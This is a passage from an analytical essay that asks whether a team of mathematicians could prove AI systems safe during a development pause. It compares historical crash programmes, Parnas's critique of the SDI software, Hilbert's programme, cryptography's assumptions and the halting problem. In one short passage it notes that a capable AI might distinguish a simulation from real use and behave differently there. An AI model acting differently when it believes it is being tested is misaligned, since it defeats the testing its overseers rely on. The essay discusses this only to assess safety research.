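|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Fission and chain reactions | A working bomb | Fast on materials, then one full test | $22bn (2008 dollars), 130,000 people, 1942–46 | Yes |
| Apollo | Mechanics and rocketry | Landing and safe return | Ground tests and frequent flights | $98bn (2008 dollars), 400,000 people, 1960–73 | Yes |
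| Human Genome Project | A way to read DNA | At most one error in 10,000 letters | Continuous | $2.7bn (1991 dollars), 2,800 researchers, 1990–2003 | Yes |
| Operation Warp Speed | The viral target and several vaccine methods | Protection in trials, then 300 million doses | Months | Over $10bn in 2020, six vaccine makers, authorisation in seven months | Vaccines yes, doses late |
| War on Cancer | Little about causes | "A cure" | Years per trial | Over $100bn in four decades, thousands of researchers | No |
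| Fifth Generation | Logic programming, but not how to make machines understand | Inferences per second, as a stand-in | Fast on speed, poor on usefulness | $400m, up to 100 researchers at the centre, 1982–92 | No |
| SDI | Much of the physics, but not the enemy's tactics | Changed over time | Parts only | $30.4bn, many contractors, 1983–93 | No |

The head counts are only roughly comparable, since some cover whole industries and others a single institute, but the successful programmes were not consistently larger than the failures. SDI cost far more than the Human Genome Project. American research on energy technology, which expanded after the 1973 oil crisis, averaged $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars between 1975 and 1980, the same as Apollo's average. The Congressional Research Service reports that people generally regard the energy programme as less successful than Apollo, and attributes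 much of the difference to their goals. The energy programme had to deliver diverse sources, commercial viability and a cleaner environment, and these goals sometimes conflicted.

### Parnas and the software nobody could test

The dispute over SDI's software is the closest historical parallel to the dispute over AI safety guarantees. Its central figure was David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years. Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, reported that the SDI Organization (SDIO) had appointed him to a panel on computing for the defence at $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and enclosed eight short essays, later published together. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, objected that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, and wrote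 that he had no political objection to defence research.

He began by noting that engineers who have tested a bridge under a few loads can be confident about the loads in between, because a slightly heavier load causes only slightly more strain. A program can work on one input and fail completely on a nearly identical one, and it has far too many possible states to check one by one. Software therefore becomes reliable through use and repair. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to fix code, and they wrote debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam.

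SDI would get no such chance, because nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack beforehand and there would be no time for repairs during a real one. The Soviet Union could also change its missiles and decoys at the last moment, so the programmers could not know exactly what the software had to recognise. More people or money would not remove any of these obstacles. Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect another 20 years of research to change that.

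In one of the essays, Parnas considered whether mathematical proof could replace the missing tests, and thought it could not. The programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long and did neat mathematical jobs, while estimates for SDI ran to ten million lines or more. That objection has weakened a great deal, as the verified helicopter software cited by ARIA's director shows. His other objection, which still holds, was that SDI had no specification anyone could trust. He wrote of a proof under those conditions, "I do not know what such a proof would mean", because even a valid one would not show that the software did what people wanted.

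In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked Parnas to rebuild an existing program with the best academic methods, to show that the methods worked in practice. He expected the job to take two to four years, but it was still going on eight years later. He reported that much of what academics recommended could be done. The hard part, he found, was making the decisions that a precise specification requires, because people often could not make them until they had used a similar system.

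### The replies

His former colleagues, the Eastport Study Group, published their answer in December 1985. Their *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the software was feasible within several years, provided that SDIO changed the design of the whole system. The contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and planned to add the software later. The group preferred loosely connected clusters of satellites that could each fight alone. It calculated that tight coordination, for example to avoid shooting twice at one missile, improved performance by only about 20% in some cases, and it concluded that such coordination caused many of the testing difficulties.

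The group agreed with Parnas that only a war could provide a full-scale test. It replied that the same is true of America's own nuclear missiles, which planners trust because each missile works separately. If one type hits its target in 16 of 20 test flights, planners can expect about 80% of a large salvo to hit. They could make the same inference about a defence made of independent parts.

That argument is good if the parts fail independently. Suppose 100 interceptors each fail one time in five. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.2¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. But suppose they all run the same program, and there is a 5% chance that it contains a flaw that the enemy's tactics will trigger in every copy. The chance of total failure is then at least 5%, however many interceptors there are. According to *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense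 Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 master's thesis by Adams, Parnas told a Senate subcommittee that spare parts protect against components that break separately but do little against a design mistake.

*Computing for SDI* (1985), a working draft apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argued instead that no law of computer science prevents a large program from being reliable without a wartime test. According to the draft, programmers could simulate battles harsher than any real one, prove parts of the code correct, and have a computer check the proofs. The draft cited AT&T's electronic telephone switching software, which was about as long as SDI's would be and had worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end.

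Parnas had no theorem to support his case against SDI. According to *Speaking as scientists*, a study of the debate, physicists could argue from fundamental physical laws, whereas computer professionals had to argue from the complexity of systems and the way people produce them. The telephone network is weak evidence that SDI's software would have been reliable. Adams quotes a letter to Congress from designers and maintainers at AT&T's own laboratories, who wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network. Telephone engineers can repair such faults because the network stays in use and a dropped call does little harm. They also don't face an opponent who is trying to make the network fail.

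Supporters of SDI also replied that the defence did not have to be perfect, only good enough to make Soviet planners doubt that an attack would succeed. SDIO told Congress's advisers that it had never aimed for a leakproof shield, despite what much of the public believed. The argument is sensible as a theory of deterrence, but it replaces the president's goal with an easier one and does not show how well the software would work.

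Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment for an outside opinion. Its report, *SDI* (1988), found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real battle, meaning that it would lose at least 90% of its performance. The report's advisory panel included Parnas and Charles Seitz, a leading member of the Eastport group. SDIO disagreed with the finding, pointing out that the armed forces had deployed Minuteman missiles and the Aegis ship defence system without complete tests. In a public debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Parnas had said, roughly, that nobody could test the system, and Seitz had replied that engineers could build it. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, judged that Seitz had not refuted Parnas.

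Nobody ever ran the decisive experiment on SDI, but there is a hint in the record of Patriot, a smaller missile defence. In February 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and a tiny rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second, enough to make its radar search the wrong part of the sky. The corrected software arrived the next day. SDI would have had to work without first going through the kind of failures that improved Patriot.

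### Why the Moon was easier than the ghetto

Since the 1970s, economists have asked why organised research solves some problems and not others. Richard Nelson's book *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) took its title from a common complaint of the time, that America could put people on the Moon but couldn't fix the schools and poverty of its inner cities. Nelson's explanation was partly political, because a Moon landing threatened few people's interests, while reforming schools or housing set groups against each other. The other part of his explanation was that engineers already knew roughly how to reach the Moon and could learn the remainder by building and testing things. Nobody had comparable know-how for teaching poor children to read, and there was no reason to think that a larger research budget would produce it on schedule.

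Nelson returned to the subject with Daniel Sarewitz in a December 2008 essay in *Nature*. They proposed three rules to help policymakers know in advance where a technological fix was likely to work, as ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* reported. The technology should itself contain most of the link between cause and effect; people should be able to judge its results by criteria that few dispute; and research should improve a standard technical core that already exists. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, summarises their main contrast, between vaccinating children and teaching them to read. Both have been researched extensively, but research has improved vaccination much more. A vaccine works in much the same way whoever gives the injection, while a reading method depends on the teacher, the school and the child.

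The rules are a rough guide. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, who turned them into a formal economic model, suggest using them to screen technologies as one step in a longer selection process. That seems the right weight to give them here too. They can show that a plan looks more like the reading problem than the vaccine, but not that it will fail.

Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat have studied the American agency that ran most wartime research outside the Manhattan Project, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. It signed more than 2,000 contracts during the Second World War, for work on radar, the proximity fuse, penicillin and much else. Their account does not support the picture of brilliant people left alone in a room. The agency took its priorities from the military, paid several teams to try different approaches to one problem, and followed the results into factories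 and onto the battlefield. It mostly applied science that already existed. Gross and Sampat also found that places with more of these contracts were still producing more patents decades later, so a crash programme can pay off long after its deadline. (The mathematicians at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, had quick feedback too, since a correct solution turned gibberish into German.)

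### Does the pattern hold?

The seven cases suggest that a crash programme works when the basic theory exists and people can test whether they have hit the target. All four successes met both conditions, and each of the failures lacked at least one. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only seven cases and it is easy to decide afterwards that the theory was ready. In 1939 Niels Bohr, a leading nuclear physicist, thought that making a bomb would be impossible without turning the whole country into a factory. On his view, the Manhattan Project would have scored badly on these conditions at the start.

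Penicillin is a partial counterexample, because it shows that fast tests can sometimes make up for missing theory. American output grew more than 300-fold between 1943 and 1945, although nobody knew how the drug killed bacteria and chemists settled its structure only towards the end. Manufacturers could try a new mould or growing method and measure the yield within days. Talent alone did not make up for the missing theory. The same wartime effort paid hundreds of excellent chemists to make penicillin without mould, and they found no practical way to do it. John Sheehan managed a full synthesis only in 1957.

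The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima also worked without a full test. Its design was much simpler than the plutonium bomb's, and the physicists had measured the properties that mattered. It illustrates the strongest form of the Eastport group's argument, that a full test is unnecessary when people understand the parts and know how they combine. People did not have that understanding of software on the scale of SDI's.

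Theory and testing look close to necessary, but other programmes had both and still failed. The Soviet Union tried to land people on the Moon with the same physics as NASA, and all four launches of its N1 rocket between 1969 and 1972 failed. Its engineers had started late and, to save time and money, had never test-fired the complete first stage on the ground. Germany had discovered fission and had outstanding physicists, but its wartime project never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. America's Synthetic Fuels Corporation, set up in 1980, relied on chemistry that engineers understood well. According to the Congressional Research Service, it closed in 1986 because oil had become cheap, the Reagan administration did not support it, and it had environmental and administrative troubles.

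The searches for HIV and Covid-19 vaccines support the hypothesis unusually well because they were similar in so many other ways. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Scientists had identified the virus, they could run trials, and a great deal of money followed. Forty years later there was still no vaccine. Most Covid-19 patients recovered, so researchers knew that the immune system could defeat the virus, and they had a good idea which protein it should attack. Almost nobody clears HIV naturally, so researchers had no successful immune response to copy.

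People remember successful crash programmes better than failed ones, which distorts the comparison. When the Federation of American Scientists lists the moonshots that "jump to mind", it names Apollo, the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project, and concludes that success takes a clear "what" and a clear "how". A list of successes cannot show this, though it may well be true, because the failures might have had both as well. Most people have never heard of failures such as the N1 or the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. Suppose only 20 of 100 crash programmes succeed, and people remember 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. They will remember 18 successes and eight failures, and conclude that about 70% of such programmes succeed. Nobody has a full register of crash programmes, so the real rate is unknown, but it is probably lower than the famous examples suggest.

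### How AI safety guarantees score

The score depends heavily on which guarantee the mathematicians are asked to prove. Verified software around an AI system scores well on every point because the theory is decades old, the specification can be exact, and a failed proof or a successful attack quickly shows where the mistake is. Like the Human Genome Project, a programme to verify the software that contains AI agents would start with a known method and need to make it cheaper and faster, which would not require many Fields medallists.

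Most people have in mind a guarantee that a powerful general-purpose system will not cause a catastrophe. That goal does badly on the factors that mattered most in past programmes. The state of prior knowledge resembles that of cancer research in 1971, and Tsimerman's remark that the right ideas do not yet exist is close to Spiegelman's complaint about Newton's laws. This assessment may be too pessimistic, as Bohr's was in 1939. But by 1942 physicists had equations for estimating the size of a bomb, and nobody has comparable equations for the safety of a language model.

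Success in this programme would be only partly well defined. A computer can check every step of a proof, so the test of whether a proof is valid is as clear as any past programme's test of success. But whether the specification and the world model are right is unclear in the way that "a cure for cancer" was. Under pressure to show results before a pause ends, mathematicians could therefore repeat the Fifth Generation project's mistake by proving many impressive theorems about properties that are easy to state, whether or not those properties matter for safety.

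Feedback is split in the same way, because a team can learn within minutes that a proof has a gap but cannot safely stage the catastrophe the proof is supposed to rule out. Parnas's objections to SDI apply almost unchanged: the conditions of real use are unknown in advance, the opponent may be intelligent, and there may be no time for repairs after the first serious failure. AI researchers have a large advantage over the SDI programmers because they can run the actual system millions of times in a simulated environment and study its mistakes. How much this helps depends on whether the system behaves the same way when the stakes are real, and a capable system might be able to distinguish a simulation from real use.

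The Eastport group's answer also applies to AI. If nobody can test a whole system, engineers can design it so that tests and proofs about the parts together support conclusions about the whole. That favours the new systems that RESI and Tegmark want, since the weights of a trained network do not divide into parts with separate jobs, and copies of one model share the same flaws.

Sarewitz and Nelson's rules support the same conclusion, and the first adds a difficulty. A vaccine protects whoever receives it, but a safety proof, like ARIA's gatekeepers, protects people only from the systems it covers. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the government itself bought the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket, so they did not have to compete in a market. AI companies would have to adopt proved systems in place of their ordinary ones, just as energy companies had to adopt new fuels, and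 synthetic fuels failed partly because alternatives were cheaper.

Money is the easiest item to fix. ARIA's budget is well under 1% of what the Manhattan Project cost, and even Colbourn's upper figure of $1 billion is less than a twentieth of it. Staffing is harder to judge. The famous physicists at Los Alamos depended on tens of thousands of people to build what they designed, and a gathering of mathematicians would likewise need engineers and AI researchers. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which in 2023 gave itself four years to solve the central problem, had a leading laboratory's models and computers.

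The army took about three years to build an atomic bomb, and NASA took eight to reach the Moon after Congress agreed to fund the effort. Only Warp Speed achieved its main result in a time comparable to a six-month pause, and it could because the scientific groundwork was in place before the emergency began.

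## How quickly have groups of mathematicians settled deep problems?

Mathematicians have sometimes solved an urgent problem within weeks. In those cases, somebody had already stated the problem exactly, and most of the necessary mathematics was known. Problems that needed new ideas took even the best groups years or decades. In the case that most resembles the plan for AI safety, the group learned after about ten years that it could not get the proof it wanted.

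### Wartime problems

The most famous wartime case is Enigma, the cipher machine of the German armed forces. When an operator typed a letter, current ran through a plugboard and three rotating wheels (rotors) and lit a lamp under a different letter. Polish radio operators picked up the first Enigma messages on 15 July 1928. The Polish army's Cipher Bureau tried and failed to read them, then set up a codebreaking course for mathematics students. Marian Rejewski, who took the course, describes what followed in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*.

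In the autumn of 1932 the bureau assigned him to work alone on the military Enigma. By the end of the year he had deduced the wiring of all three rotors, although he had handled only the simpler commercial model.

At any one setting, the machine swaps the 26 letters in 13 pairs. Operators began each message by typing a three-letter setting twice, so the first and fourth letters of every message disguised the same letter. With about 60 messages from one day, Rejewski could work out the combined effect of the first and fourth swaps. He could then separate them by exploiting the operators' habits, since many of them chose settings such as "aaa". This gave him six equations, one for each letter. The first was

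*A* = *S H P N P*⁻¹ *Q P N*⁻¹ *P*⁻¹ *H*⁻¹ *S*⁻¹,

where *A* is the first swap, *S* the plugboard, *H* the wiring between the plugboard and the rotors, *N* the right-hand rotor, *P* a turn of one step, and *Q* everything further in. Writing letters side by side means doing one rearrangement after another, and ⁻¹ means undoing it.

Rejewski knew *A* and *P*, but *S*, *H*, *N* and *Q* were too many unknowns to solve for. A German selling secrets to French intelligence supplied two months of plugboard settings, which gave Rejewski *S*. He guessed that *H* followed alphabetical order, which British codebreakers had never tried, according to *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024). A standard theorem about rearrangements then gave him *N*.

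Rejewski's problem was unusually well posed. The rotor was a fixed object, the equations described it exactly, the theory was decades old, and he could check an answer by trying to read a message with it. Even so, he considered the stolen documents decisive. The mathematician John Lawrence estimated in 2005 that Rejewski's alternative method would have needed four years for a reasonable chance of success.

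The Germans also kept changing the problem. By January 1938 the Poles were reading about 75% of the messages they intercepted. Later that year the Germans began choosing three rotors from a set of five, which raised the number of possible rotor arrangements from six to 60, more than the Polish machines could handle. In July 1939 the Poles gave their methods to the French and British.

Until then, no more than a handful of people in Britain had been working on Enigma, according to Copeland's *Enigma*. Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed a new machine, the bombe, which ruled out wrong settings by testing guesses about what a message said. Wilcox dates the first operational bombes to August 1940, 13 months after the Polish handover. An engineer, Harold Keen, had to turn the design into hardware, and his company built about 210 bombes. The British captured the German navy's three extra rotors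 from submarines. Thousands of people eventually took part, according to the AMS's *Marian Rejewski and the First Break into Enigma*.

In the United States, the Applied Mathematics Panel, set up at the end of 1942 under Warren Weaver, gave military problems to university groups. One of them, Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, had started that summer. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, Weaver had been showing officers papers on the theory of air combat, and they asked for a simpler version. The group had 18 researchers. They included Abraham Wald and the economist Milton Friedman (*Lessons from World War II statisticians survivorship bias and sequential analysis*, 2020).

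Early in 1943 a Navy officer complained that inspectors wasted ammunition by firing a fixed number of rounds in each test, even when an experienced officer could see the result early. Friedman and the group's director, Allen Wallis, asked whether a test that could stop at any point would use fewer rounds on average, with the same risk of a wrong verdict. They took the question to Wald in March, and he had a method in April.

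Suppose 5% of the shells in a good batch are duds, and 15% in a bad one. The inspector starts with a score of 1. Each dud multiplies the score by 0.15/0.05, or 3, and each working shell multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. The inspector rejects the batch if the score rises above 19 and accepts it if the score falls below 1/19, which keeps the risk of either mistake at about 5%. The inspector can reject a batch after three shells if all are duds, or accept it after 27 if all work. On average, testing a good batch takes about 50 shells, while a test with a fixed number of shells and the same risks needs nearly 100.

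Wallis and Friedman had done much of the work by specifying exactly what the test should minimise and what it should hold constant. Wald also had predecessors in Dodge and Romig, who designed two-stage inspections in 1929, and Bartky, who was extending them to many stages, according to the encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis*. It took Wald and his colleague Jacob Wolfowitz until 1948 to publish a proof that no other test with the same risks needs fewer shells on average.

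Wald had a harder problem with bombers, because he could examine only the ones that came back. His memoranda estimate how vulnerable each part of a plane is, which required assumptions about the planes nobody could inspect. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* lists under "The myth" the popular story that he simply told the air force to put armour where the surviving planes had no holes. A proof that an AI will not cause a catastrophe would similarly depend on assumptions about cases nobody has observed, with even less data.

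### Hilbert's programme

In the 1920s some of the world's leading mathematicians tried to prove that mathematics could never produce a contradiction. Logicians had found paradoxes in the new theory of sets around 1900. Even one contradiction would make proofs worthless, because in ordinary logic any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

David Hilbert put the consistency of arithmetic second on his list of open problems in 1900, and took another two decades to settle on a precise plan for proving it. Mathematicians would first write all of mathematics as a formal system, with fixed axioms and mechanical rules for handling strings of symbols. They would then prove that no sequence of steps in that system could end in "0 = 1", using only "finitary" reasoning, meaning simple arguments about finite strings that no sceptic would dispute. Tegmark and Omohundro's hope that a small, trusted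 program can check an untrusted AI's work is similar in spirit.

Hilbert had excellent help in trying to prove mathematics consistent, including from Paul Bernays, Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann. In 1924 Ackermann thought he had proved the consistency of a large part of mathematics, but he found a mistake and had to weaken the result. In 1928 Hilbert told an international congress that the proof for arithmetic was essentially done. On 8 September 1930 he ended a lecture in Königsberg with the words "We must know, we will know." The day before, at a meeting in the same city, the 24-year-old Kurt Gödel had mentioned a result that undermined Hilbert's plan.

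Gödel published two incompleteness theorems in 1931. He proved in the second that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it has axioms a computer could list and is strong enough for basic arithmetic.

For this to make sense, *F* must be able to express its own consistency. Gödel assigned a number to every string of symbols, including every proof. Being the number of a proof of 0 = 1 is then a property of whole numbers, just as being prime is. The consistency of *F*, written Con(*F*), is the statement that no number has this property.

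Gödel also constructed a sentence *G* that is true exactly when *F* has no proof of *G*. If *F* proved *G*, it would also prove that a proof of *G* exists, because any particular proof can be checked by arithmetic in *F*. That amounts to proving that *G* is false, so *F* would be inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, it has no proof of *G*, and *G* is true. This argument is simple enough to carry out inside *F*, so *F* proves "if Con(*F*), then *G*". If *F* also proved Con(*F*), it would prove *G*, which a consistent *F* cannot do.

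A system's proof of its own consistency would be worth little anyway, since an inconsistent system proves everything. The theorem undermined Hilbert's programme because finitary reasoning seems to fit entirely inside ordinary arithmetic. If arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, finitary reasoning can't prove it either, let alone the consistency of set theory. In 1931 Gödel left open the possibility that some finitary argument might lie outside his systems. Von Neumann, who had worked out the second theorem for himself within weeks of the Königsberg meeting, thought the programme was finished. Most logicians came to agree, at least about the programme as Hilbert first stated it.

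Some consistency proofs did survive. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is consistent, and that a mechanical procedure can decide every statement in it. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that full arithmetic is consistent, using finitary reasoning plus the principle that every descending sequence in a certain infinite ordering, called ε₀, eventually ends. Most mathematicians find that principle convincing, but it cannot be proved within arithmetic, so Gentzen's proof relies on a new assumption. In 1988 the logician Stephen Simpson argued that finitary means can justify a good part of everyday mathematics, much as Hilbert had wanted.

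Hilbert's group had an exact statement to prove, an advantage that an AI safety project would lack. It still took about ten years to get an answer, which came three decades after Hilbert first posed the question. Hilbert also misjudged the group's progress. He thought the proof was nearly complete two years before Gödel showed that the approach could not work. A team in the last month of a development pause could make the same mistake, and it would be under far more pressure to announce success.

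### Finding ideas and carrying out a plan

How long a large mathematical project takes depends on whether anyone has a plan when it starts. Carrying out a known plan can take enormous labour, but a coordinator can divide up the work, and adding people usually helps. Finding a plan is much harder to speed up or schedule.

The classification of finite simple groups is the largest proof that people have produced together. Groups describe symmetry, and the simple ones are the pieces that make up all finite groups, much as primes make up whole numbers. Richard Brauer proposed a promising way to identify them in 1954. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan for listing them all, and about 100 mathematicians contributed to a proof of well over 10,000 pages. Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it had a gap because Geoffrey Mason had never finished a manuscript of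 about 800 pages on one family of groups. Mathematicians relied on the theorem for 21 years before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with more than 1,200 pages.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the 1611 claim that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. His proof combined about 300 pages of argument with very large computer calculations. A team of referees spent several years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not check all the calculations. So in 2003 Hales launched Flyspeck, a project to verify every step with *proof assistants*, which are programs that check proofs written in a formal language. He expected it to take about 20 person-years. He and 21 co-authors finished in August 2014, after more than 11 years, even though he had a complete proof from the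 outset.

A later project moved faster. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked users of the proof assistant Lean to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He thought it might be his most important, but he was not completely sure of the proof. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, volunteers led by Johan Commelin verified the part that worried him in under six months and the whole theorem by July 2022. Their checking also produced new mathematics, a simpler route through part of the argument. AI agents did comparable work within weeks in 2026, though they too started from proofs people had already found.

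In spring 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. The twin prime conjecture would reduce that number to 2. In early June Terence Tao launched Polymath8, an open online collaboration, to lower Zhang's bound. The bound fell below 5 million within days, to about 60,000 later that month, to 5,414 in early July and to 4,680 by the end of July. Then progress slowed. In November James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate and was working alone, reached 600 with a different method that Tao had also found independently. Polymath8 adopted this method and reached 246 in April 2014. A known obstacle prevents methods of this kind from reaching 2.

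| Project | Finding the main ideas | Carrying out the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of finite simple groups | 18 years from Brauer's proposal to Gorenstein's plan | 11 years to the announcement, 32 to the closing of the gap |
| Kepler conjecture | 45 years from a 1953 outline by László Fejes Tóth to Hales's proof | 11 years for the computer-checked version |
| Gaps between primes | 8 years from the 2005 method that Zhang built on | 2 months to reach 4,680, then 5 months from Maynard's 600 to 246 |
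| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Much of 2019, for Scholze and Clausen | 19 months |

The division is imperfect. Aschbacher and others, for example, needed many new ideas to carry out Gorenstein's plan. But Polymath8 could cut the bound by a factor of 15,000 in two months because Zhang had already found the method. The mathematicians whom Hassabis wants to assemble would have no equivalent of Zhang's proof, at least for the stronger guarantees, so they would spend much of the pause on the kind of work listed in the middle column.

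### How long cryptography took

Cryptography is the best example of mathematicians turning a vague idea of safety into something they could prove. Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy in the 1940s, but it requires a secret key as long as the message. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, two graduate students at Berkeley, found a definition that practical systems could meet.

It works like a game. An attacker chooses two messages, and a referee encrypts one of them at random and hands over the result. The attacker then guesses which message it was. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power,

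|P(correct guess) − ½| is negligible,

which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*k* as the key length *k* grows. This ruled out some schemes that people had considered safe. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message. If "yes" always turns into the same text, an attacker can encrypt both "yes" and "no" and compare. A secure scheme therefore has to add randomness.

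Goldwasser and Micali also gave a scheme and proved that it met their definition if a certain problem about large numbers is hard, because anyone who could win the game could also solve that problem. The scheme was far too slow for ordinary use because it turned each bit of a message into a number hundreds of digits long, and practical versions took much longer to develop.

| Goal | Exact definition | Practical design | Use |
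|---|---|---|---|
| Secret messages | 1982 | 1994 | In a main encryption standard from 1998 |
| Digital signatures | 1984 | 1996 | In the matching signature standard from 2002 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else | 1985 | About 2013 | In the cryptocurrency Zcash from 2016 |
| Encryption that resists quantum computers, using the "learning with errors" problem | 2005, when Oded Regev stated the assumption | 2017 | In a US standard from 2024 |

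Cryptographers took 16 to 31 years to get from an exact statement to practical use, even though they could design their systems to suit the proofs. They also needed only a very small world model, because their specification concerned messages and keys.

Their first definition also left out attackers who do more than listen, such as those who send altered messages and watch how the receiver reacts. Researchers wrote stronger definitions around 1990, but websites still used an older encryption design with no proof that it met them, which allowed Daniel Bleichenbacher to attack it this way in 1998. The published proof for the 1994 replacement had a flaw too, which Victor Shoup found in 2001. Other researchers repaired the proof for the version in use. It took years of attacks and corrections to fix the specification, the proof and the deployed system.

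### When a trusted assumption fails

Almost every proof of this kind has the form "if this problem is hard, then this scheme is secure", and cryptographers have not proved that the underlying problems are hard. They believe the problems are hard because many capable people have tried to solve them and failed. Pimpale (2026) calls these assumptions "shaky" in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. The assumptions have mostly held up, but some have failed suddenly.

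SIKE was a scheme for agreeing on a secret key, designed to withstand quantum computers. It grew out of a 2011 proposal and reached the fourth round of the US government's competition for new standards on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. They used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Specialists had studied the scheme for over a decade without noticing that the theorem applied to it.

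AI has made such discoveries more frequent. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used their model Claude to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and to improve an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affects systems now in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Anyone can confirm the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Confirming a more subtle speed-up like the AES result is harder. A machine-checked proof helps, but experts still have to read the theorem statement, because the proof is "highly sensitive to how you've formulated" it (*Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, 2026).

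In November Anthropic reported a quantum attack on structured lattices, the problems behind the main new US cryptography standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside experts, found the attack impractical for now because breaking even the smallest standard version would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. But if engineers enlarged these systems in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than previously believed. CIRG also mentions slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers, which became possible after OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard some problems are. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthened the theory behind them.

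A more serious announcement followed on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the new post-quantum standards are unaffected. Security proofs that relied on the broken assumptions were valid, but they gave no protection against an attacker who knew the weakness.

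Goldwasser, who has since co-founded RESI because of this history, thinks such discoveries improve the field. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence should come from systems' ability to withstand scrutiny and to change after new discoveries. That is reasonable for cryptography, where engineers can replace a broken part. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the United States published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and that governments had set deadlines running to 2035 for switching to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) says the lesson for readiness is "agility, not faith in any single algorithm".

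A safety guarantee for a powerful AI would be harder to replace after a failure than a cryptographic guarantee, because the failure might be the very catastrophe it was meant to prevent. It would also have weaker support. A cryptographic assumption is usually a statement of a few lines that experts have tried to break for decades. A world model detailed enough for a general-purpose AI would be vastly longer, and by the end of a one-year pause, experts would have had at most a year to look for flaws in it.

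## What do the hardness results rule out?

*Hardness results* are theorems showing that no method solves a problem in the general case, or that no method does so efficiently. Some researchers think existing hardness results already put AI safety guarantees out of reach. The theorems are correct, but most of them concern a test that would work for every possible system, and mathematicians in a development pause would only have to deal with the systems people want to use.

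### No test works for every program

Suppose a program called Safe always reports correctly whether any other program will ever do some forbidden act, such as launching a missile. For any program *P* and any input *D*, we can build an agent that runs *P* on *D* in a part of memory where *P* cannot affect anything else. If *P* ever finishes, the agent launches the missile.

The agent is dangerous exactly when *P* finishes, so Safe could be used to decide whether any program finishes on any input. This is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it, so Safe cannot exist.

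Turing's own result has a short proof. Suppose a program called Halts could solve the problem. We could then write a program *G* that reads the text of another program and uses Halts to check whether that program would finish when given its own text. *G* runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When *G* is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Halts reports about it, so Halts is wrong about *G* and cannot solve the problem.

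Classifying even a short agent correctly can require Safe to solve a very hard mathematical problem. Suppose *P* searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, meaning positive whole numbers with *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ and *n* greater than 2. The resulting agent is only a few lines long. It is safe because no such numbers exist, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the argument to almost every question about what programs do. According to Rice's theorem, if some programs have a given behaviour and others do not, no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever print a password. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, which an algorithm can easily check.

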